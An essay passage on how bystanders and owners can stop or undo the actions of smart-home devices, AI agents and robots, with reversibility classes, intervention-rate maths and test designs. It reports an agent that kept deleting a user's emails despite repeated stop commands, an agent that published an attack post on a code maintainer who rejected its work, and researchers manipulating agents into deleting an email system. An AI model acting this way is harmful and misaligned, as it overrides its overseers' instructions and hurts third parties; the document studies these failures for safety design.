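This would not make an abusive home safe. Experts told Bowles that disabling a device can provoke further violence, because the abuser can see that somebody has disabled it. Zeng and Roesner also warn that their app would not stop a malicious administrator from denying someone control. A victim may need the manufacturer's help to remove the abuser's access altogether. A 2024 California law requires carmakers to end an abuser's remote access to a survivor's car on request. Smart locks and thermostats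 need a similar process, with checks to prevent an abuser from using it to lock out the victim.

Giving every visitor full control would create other dangers. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) describes how someone with brief physical access to a smart home, including a short-term guest, could use that access for lasting surveillance. Visitors should therefore be able to turn up the heating but not add devices, create accounts or write rules that continue after they leave.

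### Whose wish should prevail?

For comfort, the person in the room should usually prevail for a limited time. The owner's best argument is that they pay for the heating, but one night costs little. Suppose a house loses 200 watts of heat for each degree by which it is warmer than outside. Keeping it 3°C warmer for eight hours takes:

200 watts × 3 × 8 hours = 4.8 kilowatt-hours

At 8 pence per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 38 pence. Few hosts would want a guest to lie awake to save that. If a lodger did it every night for six months, it would cost about £70, and the owner could reasonably expect to discuss it.

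Besides costing more, warming the whole house may keep somebody else awake, so a guest should be able to heat just their own room where the system allows it. The owner should also be able to set a maximum temperature for a room where a baby sleeps. Tenants have a stronger claim than guests because they live there, and should be able to change the rules as well as override them. A landlord who includes heating in the rent may want a limit, but that limit should still allow a comfortable temperature.

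Privacy is harder because stopping a recording can defeat its purpose. *Privacy perceptions and designs of bystanders in smart homes*, by Yao, Basdeo and colleagues, drew on seven focus groups with 18 participants, according to team member McDonough (2019). The participants discussed several ideas, including letting bystanders ask for control of a device. Asking is a reasonable way to settle whether a speaker should listen during dinner, but it is too weak a protection against a camera in a room where somebody sleeps or undresses.

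In such a room, the person using it should be able to block the camera without anyone's permission, for example with a shutter. He et al. suggest barring visitors from camera functions, but a guest who closes a shutter still can't watch the video or move the camera. The owner has a better case for keeping control of a camera outside the front door, since a burglar could otherwise switch it off. A parent may also have good reason to film a nursery while a nanny works there, but the nanny should at least know about the camera and should never have one in their own bedroom.

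Bystanders have even less power once a device has recorded them. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) found that only the primary account could delete data, and recommended giving bystanders a way to request deletion. A request is better than an automatic right to deletion, because recordings may be evidence of a burglary or of abuse. But if the owner is the abuser, somebody else has to decide whether to delete the recording.

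The person in the room should not always be able to override safety functions. A visitor who silences a smoke alarm because it is annoying could endanger people asleep upstairs. But a visitor may also set off the alarm by burning toast, and many alarms have a button that quietens them for about ten minutes unless the smoke is thick. That button is safe enough for a visitor to use. Neither a visitor nor the owner should be able to disable the alarm for longer while people are at home, and nobody should be able to silence it remotely.

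Doors need different rules for entering and leaving. A visitor should not be able to unlock the front door for strangers, or create a rule that opens it whenever somebody rings the bell. The owner can reasonably keep that power because everyone in the home depends on the lock. But anyone inside must be able to open the door by hand and leave, even if the internet is down or the owner has locked it from a phone. An exception is a toddler, whom parents may need to keep in with a high latch.

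## What can be undone after a software agent acts, and by whom

Bystanders to a software agent's actions often have no controls nearby, unlike a guest in an automated home, who is at least in the same room as the thermostat. They include the client who receives an email the agent wrote, the colleague whose document it edits and the stranger it names in a blog post. They may have no account with the company that makes the agent and may not know who owns it.

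Many bystanders won't know that an agent is involved. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, most of which do not disclose to users or third parties by default that they are AI. Particle.news' *MIT Index Finds AI Agents Proliferating With High Autonomy* puts the number at 21. A client who gets an odd email from a consultant's agent will probably assume the consultant wrote it, and reply. That works if the consultant reads the reply, but if the agent answers it, several more messages may follow before a person notices the problem.

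Bystanders also tend to find out about a software agent's action only after it has happened. A diner can see a robot's arm coming, but the recipient of an email can't object until it has arrived. Bystanders usually care most about whether anyone can undo the action, and whether they have to rely on the agent's owner to do it.

### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by what can be recovered afterwards, and suggests how freely an agent should act in each. The examples in the table are illustrative.

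| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading a calendar | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
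| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing someone's access to an account | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Not possible | Emailing confidential figures to a client | Never act alone |

An agent's change can be reversed exactly only if someone saved the earlier state in full, the person restoring it can do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

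Bystanders usually need someone else's help to undo what an agent has done. If an agent moves a patient's appointment, the patient may still have the confirmation showing the old time, but only the clinic can restore the original slot, which may already have gone to someone else. The main exception is a colleague with editing rights to a shared document, who can often open the version history and restore the text.

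The class of an action therefore depends on who would have to undo it. Waghmare and Sufi assess each action for a "principal", the actor whose permissions are in question. If the principal is the owner, an edit may count as restorable even though the people who rely on the file can't restore it. If the owner lets an agent act freely for that reason, those people may be left with mistakes they can't fix.

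Researchers also disagree about email. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes based on a method from database theory that gives each step of a long job a compensating step in case the job fails later. It counts a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction, just as a traveller can cancel a ticket for a fee. Waghmare and Sufi class a message intended for outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can delete the stored copy.

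Zhai and colleagues ask whether the agent can still deliver what its user wants. A correction may be enough for that, but not for a recipient who has already cancelled a flight because of the first email. The stricter class therefore suits bystanders better, although the owner should still send the correction.

### How many actions are irreversible?

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to other software. Of these, 333 change nothing. They labelled 115 of the other 203 irreversible, 39 hard to recover, 18 compensable and 31 restorable.

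These labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance. One researcher then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools rated in the review, 75 kept their draft class, 67 moved to a stricter one and six moved to a more lenient one. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft had classed as restorable, but the review put only two tools from the whole sample in that class.

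The drafts may therefore overstate how much people can undo. Some of the differences, though, come from assumptions about who might see a change. For example, an edit to a calendar may also send an automatic notification. The notification doesn't count under the draft rules, but a stricter reviewer could treat it as something nobody can take back. Independent reviewers have not yet checked the labels.

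A count of tools also doesn't show how often agents use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on its Claude models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Almost half the actions were in software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files hundreds of times before sending anything to anyone.

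The low percentage is more reassuring for someone who runs a coding agent than for bystanders, because the actions that reach outsiders are the ones that are hard to reverse. Even 0.8% of a million actions is about 8,000. The percentage also relies on Claude's classification of the actions, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers' systems did with the results.

### One wrong date

Suppose a consultant asks an agent to move a workshop to 21 May, and the agent uses 14 May by mistake. It edits a shared schedule, emails the client and books a room at a conference centre. The consultant notices an hour later.

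| Action | What the owner can do | What others can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the shared schedule | Correct the date or restore an earlier version | A colleague with editing rights can do the same, but a reader can only ask | Plans based on the wrong date |
| Emails the client | Send a correction | The client can query the date but cannot withdraw the email | Travel the client has already booked |
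| Books the room | Cancel it and pay any fee | The conference centre can cancel or waive the fee | The fee, and a customer it turned away |

The schedule looks easiest to fix, but a colleague has since added the catering order further down the page. If the consultant restores the whole earlier file to correct the date, that addition will be lost.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's mistaken edit to small text files. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the later work in all eight cases where someone else had since changed the file. A more cautious method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file after the agent, so it preserved later work but also left the agent's mistake in place.

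The best method was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. When the colleague had changed a different paragraph, it removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in all four cases. When both had changed the same line, it left the decision to a person. In each test the edits came one after another, so the tests didn't cover what happens if people are typing while the undo runs.

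The same problem can be harder to spot in a database. In another test, an agent created a table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted the row and returned the database to its state before the agent acted, so a check against that state would have reported a perfect recovery. An undo button should therefore show whose later work it will remove, and notify those people if the owner presses it anyway.

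Waghmare and Sufi treat an action as compensable if the principal accepts whatever difference remains. The consultant may accept a £50 fee for cancelling the booking, and the fee compensates the conference centre. But if the centre turned away another customer during that hour, nobody will ask whether that customer accepts the result.

Delaying irreversible steps until later in a task, as Zhai and colleagues suggest, would prevent some of this. If the agent emails the client last, the consultant has a chance to spot the wrong date in the schedule before the client sees it.

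Zhai and colleagues also tested how an agent could handle a change of instructions partway through a task. The agent went back only to the earliest action that conflicted with the new instructions and could not be exactly undone, then continued from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this produced results about as good as starting again and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. But only the user could send the new instructions, so a client who replied "I'm away on the 14th" would still depend on the consultant to pass that on.

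### Few research systems offer a rollback

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state, and often also reversing decisions that depended on the state being undone. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, whereas only 27 offered any rollback for decisions affected by it, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

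The researchers describe these counts as estimates rather than a complete tally. They searched specifically for work on rollback and deletion, so a poorly aimed search is unlikely to explain the gap. But they surveyed research more than products, and an ordinary file service may keep old versions regardless of what the agent does.

Stored information can also affect someone long after the agent acts. If the client asks the consultant to delete a home address, the agent may remove it from its contact list but keep it in a summary of an old conversation. Ding and colleagues warn that deleted records can survive in such derived copies. The client can't see the agent's memory, so they may learn that it kept the address only when a parcel arrives there.

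### Owners interrupt agents for their own reasons

The best data on stopping agents come from people who chose to run them. In Anthropic's study, people who had used Claude Code, a coding agent, for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, the stretches of work between a user's messages. More experienced people interrupted it in about 9% of turns, although they were also more likely to let it run without having to get approval for each action. They seem to have supervised it by watching for trouble instead of checking every step in advance.

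The most common reason for interrupting the agent was to supply technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Harm to somebody else is not among the five common reasons Anthropic lists. That is unsurprising, since a coding tool's mistakes usually affect its user first, but it means the figures are little evidence of whether an owner would step in to protect a stranger.

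Anthropic also found that 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop. That human normally works for whoever runs the agent, and a client who receives an email from the agent is not in the loop.

Asking the owner for permission is also a weak protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. To test how carefully people read them, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than usual.

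An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic made it the default for most subscribers in August 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that the check is better than constantly asking people for approval but points out that it would still miss 11%.

The check also covers actions that reach outside the user's own systems, which should protect some bystanders. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, but the agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, which colleagues might have needed.

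But a safety check for dangerous commands would probably not catch a wrong workshop date, because the email to the client would look like hundreds of harmless ones. Owners also look in less often when approval is automatic. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, so a client's complaint could also wait nine times longer before the owner sees it.

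### The inbox that its owner could not save from a phone

Staufer and colleagues recorded emergency stops among the features of each agent they studied. They rate autonomy on a five-level scale by the user's role, from operating the agent at level 1 to only observing it at level 5. The AI Agent Index website places agents that control a web browser at levels 4 and 5, with limited scope to intervene once they are running. The team worked from public documents and did not test the agents, so a documented stop might still fail when someone needs it.

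In February 2026, Summer Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Yue was the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, according to Krebs on Security (2026). She asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox.

Yue's real inbox was so large that the software shortened its record of the conversation to make room. This removed her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails. Willison describes Yue's screenshot, in which she asks the agent at 6 pm what it is doing, then tells it to stop three times in the next three minutes, the last time in capital letters, while it keeps issuing commands.

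Yue ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't stop it until she had killed all the processes on the machine. The agent's reply included an apology and a promise that it would not happen again, but the promise offers little assurance because the software had just lost an explicit instruction.

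Her stop command failed because it was another message to the agent. *OpenClaw reveals iOS and Android mobile apps at last* (Hale, 2026) reports that OpenClaw released phone apps in June. A stop button in an app would be more reliable only if it bypassed the agent, like a robot's separate emergency circuit.

At least one of the commands moved emails to the trash, where the inbox's owner can usually recover them for a while. But a sender, such as a job applicant waiting for a reply, could not have known that an agent had thrown the email away, and could have returned it to the inbox only by sending it again.

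### A maintainer with no way to stop the agent

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small improvement to the code, responding, according to Willison, to a task marked "good first issue". Shambaugh rejected the proposal because he had written up the task to help new programmers learn and the project required a human to be involved in new contributions.

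The agent then researched Shambaugh and published an 1,100-word post attacking him by name. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh found that the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity. The agent later published an apology but left the original post online.

Shambaugh could reject the code because he had authority over matplotlib. He had no authority over the agent's website and did not know who ran it, so his only remedy was to publish his own account. Shambaugh reports that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then attributed invented quotations to him in its coverage and admitted that AI had produced them.

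Shambaugh could complain to Ars Technica, which apologised and corrected the record, but he had no identifiable person or organisation to complain to about the original post. He was also unusually well prepared, since he recognised that the post's author was an agent and had time to write a reply the same day. Someone who mistook the agent for an obsessive human might reasonably have feared for their safety.

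The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's account of their statement. The operator said they had set up the agent as a social experiment, usually sent it replies of five to ten words, and had not read the attack before the agent published it. When the agent reported criticism of it, the operator told it to act more professionally. They left it running for six days after the attack.

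Nobody can verify the operator's story. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The difference matters less to someone in his position than to AI researchers, because in all three cases the post was online and he could not reach the person who could take it down.

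The account stopped posting after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, but this could not undo the first post. Under Waghmare and Sufi's classification, that post was irreversible once people had read it.

### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Shambaugh wants rules requiring that AI agents be identified and traceable to their owners, that those owners be liable, and that platforms enforce the rules. A label alone would have helped him little, because he already knew he was dealing with an agent. It would help the client with the wrong date more, because the client could ask the consultant to check what the agent had done.

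Being able to trace the agent to its operator would have helped Shambaugh more, because he could have asked the operator to switch it off on the first day. The operator's name wouldn't have to be public, because the platform could verify it, pass on complaints and disclose it only when a court required it.

Making owners' names public would invite a different kind of abuse. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. Some owners also have good reasons to stay anonymous, for example if their agents publish records of police misconduct.

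Tracing an agent to its operator is difficult. The operator had used models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing, and people can run some models entirely on their own computers. Particle.news' *Autonomous OpenClaw Agent Targets Maintainer, Raising Fresh Alarms Over AI Accountability* reports experts' warnings that no dependable technical method can trace a misbehaving agent to its operator. The platform where an agent posts or sends messages is therefore better placed than the model's maker to check who owns the agent. The platform can refuse to let an automated account operate without a verified owner, although some people would pass their agents off as human to avoid this.

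People might also pretend to be agents. The AI Incident Database copy of Shambaugh's post cites an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. If blaming an agent reduced an owner's liability, more people would have a reason to do it. The account holder should be responsible whether a person or an agent acted.

### A contact that reaches a person

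Identifying an agent does little to help a bystander if nobody answers complaints about it. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to deal with comments itself, so complaints sent to the agent mostly didn't reach the operator. A contact address has to bypass the agent and reach someone who can stop it.

Bystanders should not be able to give the agent new orders through this contact page. Particle.news reports that Northeastern University researchers could persuade OpenClaw agents they did not own to leak information and waste resources. In one test, they got an agent to delete an email system. A safer contact page would offer a few fixed choices, such as "wrong person", "wrong information" and "stop contacting me", and send any written explanation only to the owner.

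A competitor could still flood the page with false complaints. To limit the damage, each complaint could pause only the messages to the person who made it, until the owner has reviewed the complaint. The consultant's agent would stop writing to that one client but keep writing to everyone else. An agent sending the same harmful message to thousands of people needs a broader stop, which the email service could apply once enough separate recipients had complained.

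Fraudsters might also imitate the contact link to collect passwords, so the email service should provide the button itself, outside the message text.

### Would a delay help?

Gmail lets people cancel an email for up to 30 seconds after sending it. An agent could hold its messages much longer, since few are urgent. Sending the email to the client is otherwise irreversible, but during the delay it would meet all the conditions for exact restoration: a saved draft exists, the owner can withdraw the email without help, and no outsider has seen it.

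Delaying an agent's messages helps only if someone checks them before they are sent. An operator who leaves an agent running for six days after it has attacked somebody would probably not notice a message held for an hour. People who approve 97% of requests would not read every delayed email carefully either.

Delays should therefore apply to the few messages most likely to hurt someone, such as a first email to a stranger. If an agent sends 200 emails a day and three go to strangers, the owner might read those three. A post that criticises a private individual by name should wait until a person approves it, however long that takes. MJ Rathbun's attack would then have been published only if the agent's operator had approved it.

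Some messages are too urgent to delay. A pharmacy's agent that discovers a dangerous mistake in a prescription should warn the patient at once, because waiting an hour could do more harm than a clumsy email. The owner could exempt such warnings in advance, but a malicious owner could then exempt everything, so delays mostly protect people from careless owners.

### Letting recipients refuse further messages

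A recipient should also be able to stop an agent from contacting them again. American law already requires senders of commercial email to honour such a request within 10 business days. An agent could send hundreds of messages in that time, so the limit for automated messages should be minutes. The email service should enforce the request, because an agent can lose track of an instruction, as Yue's did.

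This would let the recipient stop the messages but not change anything else. The client could end the emails about the workshop, but could not cancel the room or see the consultant's other correspondence. The consultant could still write to the client personally, so a mistaken or spiteful refusal would take up a few minutes of the consultant's time.

Some people would abuse the ability to block an agent's messages. A tenant might block a landlord's agent and later claim never to have received a notice. The service should therefore tell the sender about the block, so that the landlord can send the notice by post. An abusive partner with access to someone's email might block messages from a support service, so the recipient should be able to see and remove every block. It makes sense for only the operator to restart a robot, but only the recipient should decide when a blocked agent may write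 to them again.

The attack on Shambaugh was a public post, so blocking messages would not have helped him. For public posts, a platform could hide an automated post when the person it names complains, and restore it if a human agrees to take responsibility for it. American copyright law has a similar procedure. A website takes down material after a complaint, and normally puts it back if the person who posted it objects and the complainant doesn't sue.

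Companies could misuse this to hide critical reviews, at least briefly. Letting any identified person restore the post immediately would limit that, and the platform could ignore people who repeatedly complain without good reason. The platform should also keep a copy of the post. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account because he wanted a public record of what had happened.

Under this rule, MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to either leave the attack hidden or sign it with their own name. If they had signed it, Shambaugh would at least have known whom to ask for a correction.

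## How to measure whether bystanders can intervene

Many arguments about stop buttons and undo depend on what strangers would do, which companies could test. The test has to be a surprise, because someone who already knows to press a red button doesn't have to notice the problem or decide to act.

### A staged fault that nobody expects

Researchers already stage robot failures for other purposes. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), people retrieved items with the help of a robotic crash cart (a trolley of emergency medical supplies) without being told that it might make mistakes. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) staged failures for 54 people who had never worked with robots. Most were students or university staff, and the oldest was 39.

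*Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) suggests that people usually react to a robot's mistakes, but often slowly. In its study of a robot that handled coffee pods, people reacted to nearly 98% of the errors and physically stepped in to help in 69% of interactions. They took 18.8 seconds to react on average, though the times varied so much that a few very slow reactions probably raised the average. These people were dealing with the robot directly, so a bystander might take longer.

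A test of whether bystanders can stop an AI system could borrow these methods and add a stop control and a deadline. The following version is a proposal. A company invites people who have never seen its serving robot to a mock café, supposedly to comment on the menu. The robot has the same stop button and sign that it would have in a real restaurant, but nobody mentions them. After ten minutes, the robot starts pushing a tray of empty plastic cups towards the edge of a table. The cups will fall after 20 seconds unless the participant stops the robot.

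| Step | What to record | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Glances, expressions and remarks, then an interview | The person realises that something is wrong |
| Decide | Movement towards the robot, calls for help, reasons for doing nothing | They try to stop it |
| Find | Time spent looking, places they try first | They reach the right control |
| Operate | Wrong buttons, failed presses | The control triggers a stop |
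| Stop it in time | Time from the start of the fault until the robot is still | The cups stay on the table |
| See that it worked | Repeated presses, attempts to hold the robot | They step back |
| Recover | Time until the robot is working again, and who restarted it | Nobody is in its way when it restarts |

Noticing is the hardest of these to observe. *Why the face?* (2025) recorded people's faces as they watched videos of humans and robots making mistakes, and videos in which nothing went wrong. Its special camera would make people in a café wary, so ordinary video and an interview would be better there.

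Half the participants should see the robot do something odd but correct, such as backing towards a chair to let a wheelchair past. Anyone who stops it has made a false stop. People tend to behave well when researchers may be watching, so this test will miss most of the stops that people make for fun. To count those, the company also needs a trial in a real street or restaurant, with video to show which stops had a good reason.

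Each person can take part only once, because a second fault would not surprise them. In *Calling for Backup* (2026), 59 children aged 8 to 10 experienced a series of robot errors. Their frustration grew with each error and was their main reaction by the third.

### Consent, safety and who takes part

People can't give fully informed consent to a surprise, but they can agree to be near a robot, to be filmed and to learn the full purpose only at the end. They should be free to leave at any time and to have their recording deleted. The University of Melbourne's ethics committee approved the study in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, and the researchers explained its purpose to participants at the end of the session. A company without an ethics committee should ask an outside one to review its test.

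The staged fault should look wrong but be unable to hurt anyone. The robot should move slowly and push too weakly to injure a hand, and a researcher should have a separate way to stop it. A humanoid that might fall when someone presses the stop button needs a harness, and engineers should test its falls with nobody nearby.

It would be unethical to make a parent believe that a robot is about to injure their child, so the test uses a tray of cups instead. People would probably act faster to save a child, so the test could underestimate how many people would act in a serious emergency.

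Children need a parent's permission to join a study and should also agree themselves. *Calling for Backup* shows that eight-year-olds can take part in a study with staged robot errors. For younger children, researchers could turn finding and pressing the button into a game, without staging an error.

Researchers should report results for disabled people separately, because an average can hide a complete failure. Suppose 60 people take part, including six wheelchair users. If none of the wheelchair users can reach the button but everyone else can, the overall success rate is still 90%.

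A blind participant may not notice plastic cups sliding quietly across a table. That result is useful because real faults can also be quiet, but a participant who doesn't notice the fault won't try to press the button. A second version of the test with a noisy fault would show whether blind people can find and press the button.

### Calculating the intervention rate

The intervention rate is the share of harmful actions that bystanders present actually stop in time. For one bystander, it is the product of five probabilities:

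intervention rate = P(notice) × P(decide) × P(find) × P(operate) × P(in time)

Each probability is conditional, which means that it covers only people who completed the previous step. For example, P(find) is the share who find the control among those who decided to act. With invented figures, the result might be:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.31

Out of 100 people, 90 notice the fault, 72 decide to act, 43 find the button, 39 operate it and 31 stop the robot in time. More than two thirds fail, even though no single step looks disastrous.

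If a better position and a clearer sign raised P(find) from 0.6 to 0.9, the intervention rate would rise to about 47%. Making everybody notice the fault instead would raise it only to about 35%. Improving the weakest step usually helps most, although another step may be cheaper to improve.

The other probabilities may also change. People who find the button only because of the new sign may be slower than those who would have found it anyway. If this lowered P(in time) from 0.8 to 0.7, the intervention rate would be 41% instead of 47%. The company should therefore repeat the whole test after changing the design.

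Several bystanders might do better than one. If three people each had an independent 31% chance of stopping the robot, at least one would succeed 67% of the time. But their chances may not be independent, because people may wait for each other to act, and none of the three can see a button hidden behind the robot. Companies should therefore test groups as well as individuals.

### How many false stops are too many?

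An open stop can be worthwhile even if bystanders miss most harmful actions, provided they don't stop too many harmless ones. A model from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) helps to work out the limit. In the model, a robot is designed to benefit a human but is uncertain how much a particular action would do so. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Switching off has a value of 0.

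If the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the human stops the robot only when the action would do harm. But if the human makes mistakes, acting at once may be better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

Their question is whether a robot has an incentive to leave its off switch working. A designer could use the same reasoning to decide whether to give bystanders a stop button. Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1. Always proceeding is worth:

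0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

Now suppose bystanders stop a share *h* of the harmful actions and a share *f* of the harmless ones. The average value becomes:

9 × (1 − *f*) − 5 × (1 − *h*)

This is more than 4 if *f* is less than 5/9 of *h*. If bystanders stop 31% of harmful actions, an open stop is worthwhile as long as they stop fewer than about 17% of harmless ones. If they stop 47% of harmful actions, the limit rises to about 26%.

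For comparison, the illustration based on Expo.02 had one false stop about every 20 hours. If each delivery took half an hour, bystanders would halt about 2.5% of them, far below either limit.

The calculation assumes that a stop has no downside and prevents all of the harm. But a stop may require a visit from an employee or make a humanoid fall. The table shows how the limit changes if every stop causes a loss, measured on the same scale as the gain of 10 and the loss of 50.

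| Cost of each stop | Share of harmless actions that bystanders can halt before the open stop no longer pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 50 | None |

In the last row, stopping a harmful action does as much damage as letting it continue, so the button is useless.

The calculation also assumes that a stopped action loses all its value, which is too pessimistic for a robot that can continue after a pause. If a false stop reduced a delivery's value by a tenth and did no other harm, an open stop would be worth having even if bystanders interrupted every harmless delivery once.

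Other safeguards make the limit stricter. If the robot's sensors already prevent half of the harmful actions, bystanders have less harm left to prevent, and the limit falls from 17% to about 9%. A remote operator who catches some of the problems also lowers the limit.

Harmful actions are usually much rarer than one in ten, but an injury can be far more than five times as bad as a delivery is good. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the harm is 500 times the usual gain, the limit is about 16%, almost the same as before.

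Another assumption is that one person's gain can offset another's injury. Someone might reject this because the pedestrian never agreed to the risk. They could then give the injury more weight, or conclude that no such calculation can settle whether the pedestrian should have a button.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. This model does not fit bystanders well, since they may fail to stop a very dangerous robot because they can't find the button. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and argues that the original assumptions are usually unrealistic. A company should therefore measure *h* and *f* instead of assuming that people will act sensibly when it matters.

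### Pass marks for safety symbols

Standard tests already exist for the sign beside the button. One of them, ISO 9186-1 (ISO, 2014), measures how well people understand a graphical symbol. At least 66.7% have to understand it, according to *Pictograms for safer medication handling by health care workers*. The American standard ANSI Z535.3 recommends at least 85% correct answers and no more than 5% "critical confusions", in which people take the sign to mean the opposite of what it should.

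*Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991) explains how to test symbols for the American standard. Participants write down what each symbol in a booklet means and what to do about it. For a picture of a hand and gears, "be careful" is a poor answer because it does not mention keeping hands away from the machine. The protocol includes older people because research had found that they have more difficulty with symbols.

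*A comparative investigation of machine learning algorithms for predicting safety signs comprehension* (Rostamzadeh, Abouhossein and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of 20 safety signs with 2,310 male construction workers in Tehran. The emergency stop sign scored 49.4% for comprehension, well below both pass marks, and the workers rated it the least familiar of the 20. Only the no-smoking sign reached 85%.

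Experts deliberately chose rarely used signs, so the results are probably worse than for safety signs in general. The scoring gave partial credit for uncertain answers, so 49.4% is not exactly the share of workers who understood the sign. But if people who work around machinery struggle with it, shoppers and diners may well do worse.

ISO (2023) lists an emergency stop sign showing a hand above a button, but notes that the comprehension data for it are not usable. The entry requires a text label unless the sign comes with a manual, instructions or training. Bystanders have no manual or training, so a robot's sign needs words such as "Press to stop in an emergency".

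People can misunderstand a symbol even after years of use. In 1982, NIST, the American standards agency, published tests in which people often misidentified the symbols for radiation, biohazards and lasers, even though these had long been standard.

A good score also doesn't show that people would stop a robot in time. Test participants know they have to look at the sign and can take as long as they need, while somebody in a restaurant may never notice it. Testing the sign first is still worthwhile because it is cheap and can rule out a confusing design before the company stages any faults.

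### Can a three-year-old open a car boot from the inside?

A closer parallel is American research on car boots, which tested whether small children could use an emergency control. Eleven children died in the summer of 1998 after shutting themselves in car boots, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Interior Trunk Releases* (1999), a proposal from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In 1984 the regulator had rejected a petition for a release handle inside the boot, partly because it had no data showing that anyone was likely to need one. Companies could make the same mistake with stop buttons if they treat a lack of data as evidence that bystanders don't need them.

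After the deaths, NHTSA convened a panel of experts. A child psychologist told the panel that trapped small children tend to "shut down" and wait for rescue, so the release had to be very simple. General Motors found that most children aged three to six could use its handle, which stayed lit for 30 minutes after the boot closed. The company warned that no design would save every child. It also made a switch that someone had to move deliberately before the boot would latch.

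A psychologist advised Ford that very young children grasp an interesting object and pull it towards themselves, so the company made a glowing handle that worked with a short pull. Ford tested the handle and its symbol on 27 children aged three to five, and 18 at least partly recognised what they meant. A robot's designers could similarly build on what frightened people naturally do, such as pushing the machine away, by making a firm push on its body trigger a stop.

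The proposed rule required a release inside the car boot that people could easily see with the lid closed, but set no minimum success rate. NHTSA estimated that a detailed performance standard would take four or five years, while a release like Ford's cost about $2 per car. NHTSA issued the final rule in October 2000 (NHTSA, 2001).

Inman, VanderStoep and Lynam (2003), in *Effectiveness of Manual Trunk Release Handles*, later tested three handles in a simulated car boot with children aged three and four. They recorded whether each child succeeded and how long it took. Older children did better, the failure rate among three-year-olds was "quite high", and no handle produced faster responses than the others.

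Regulators could do the same with robots by requiring a visible stop now and adding a pass mark once there is enough evidence. The delay would matter less than it did with car boots if companies had to publish their test results in the meantime.

### How many people does a test need?

If nobody fails in a test with *n* people, the true failure rate could still be above zero. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for the highest rate that is consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

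upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

About 60 people have to succeed, with no failures, to show that fewer than 5% would fail. With 59 people, the upper limit on the failure rate is just under 5%. Quality Digest also gives 59 as the number for factories that want to show that at least 95% of their products are sound. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* approximates the limit as 3/*n*, which gives 60 people. If one person fails, the company needs to test 93 people in total to support the same claim.

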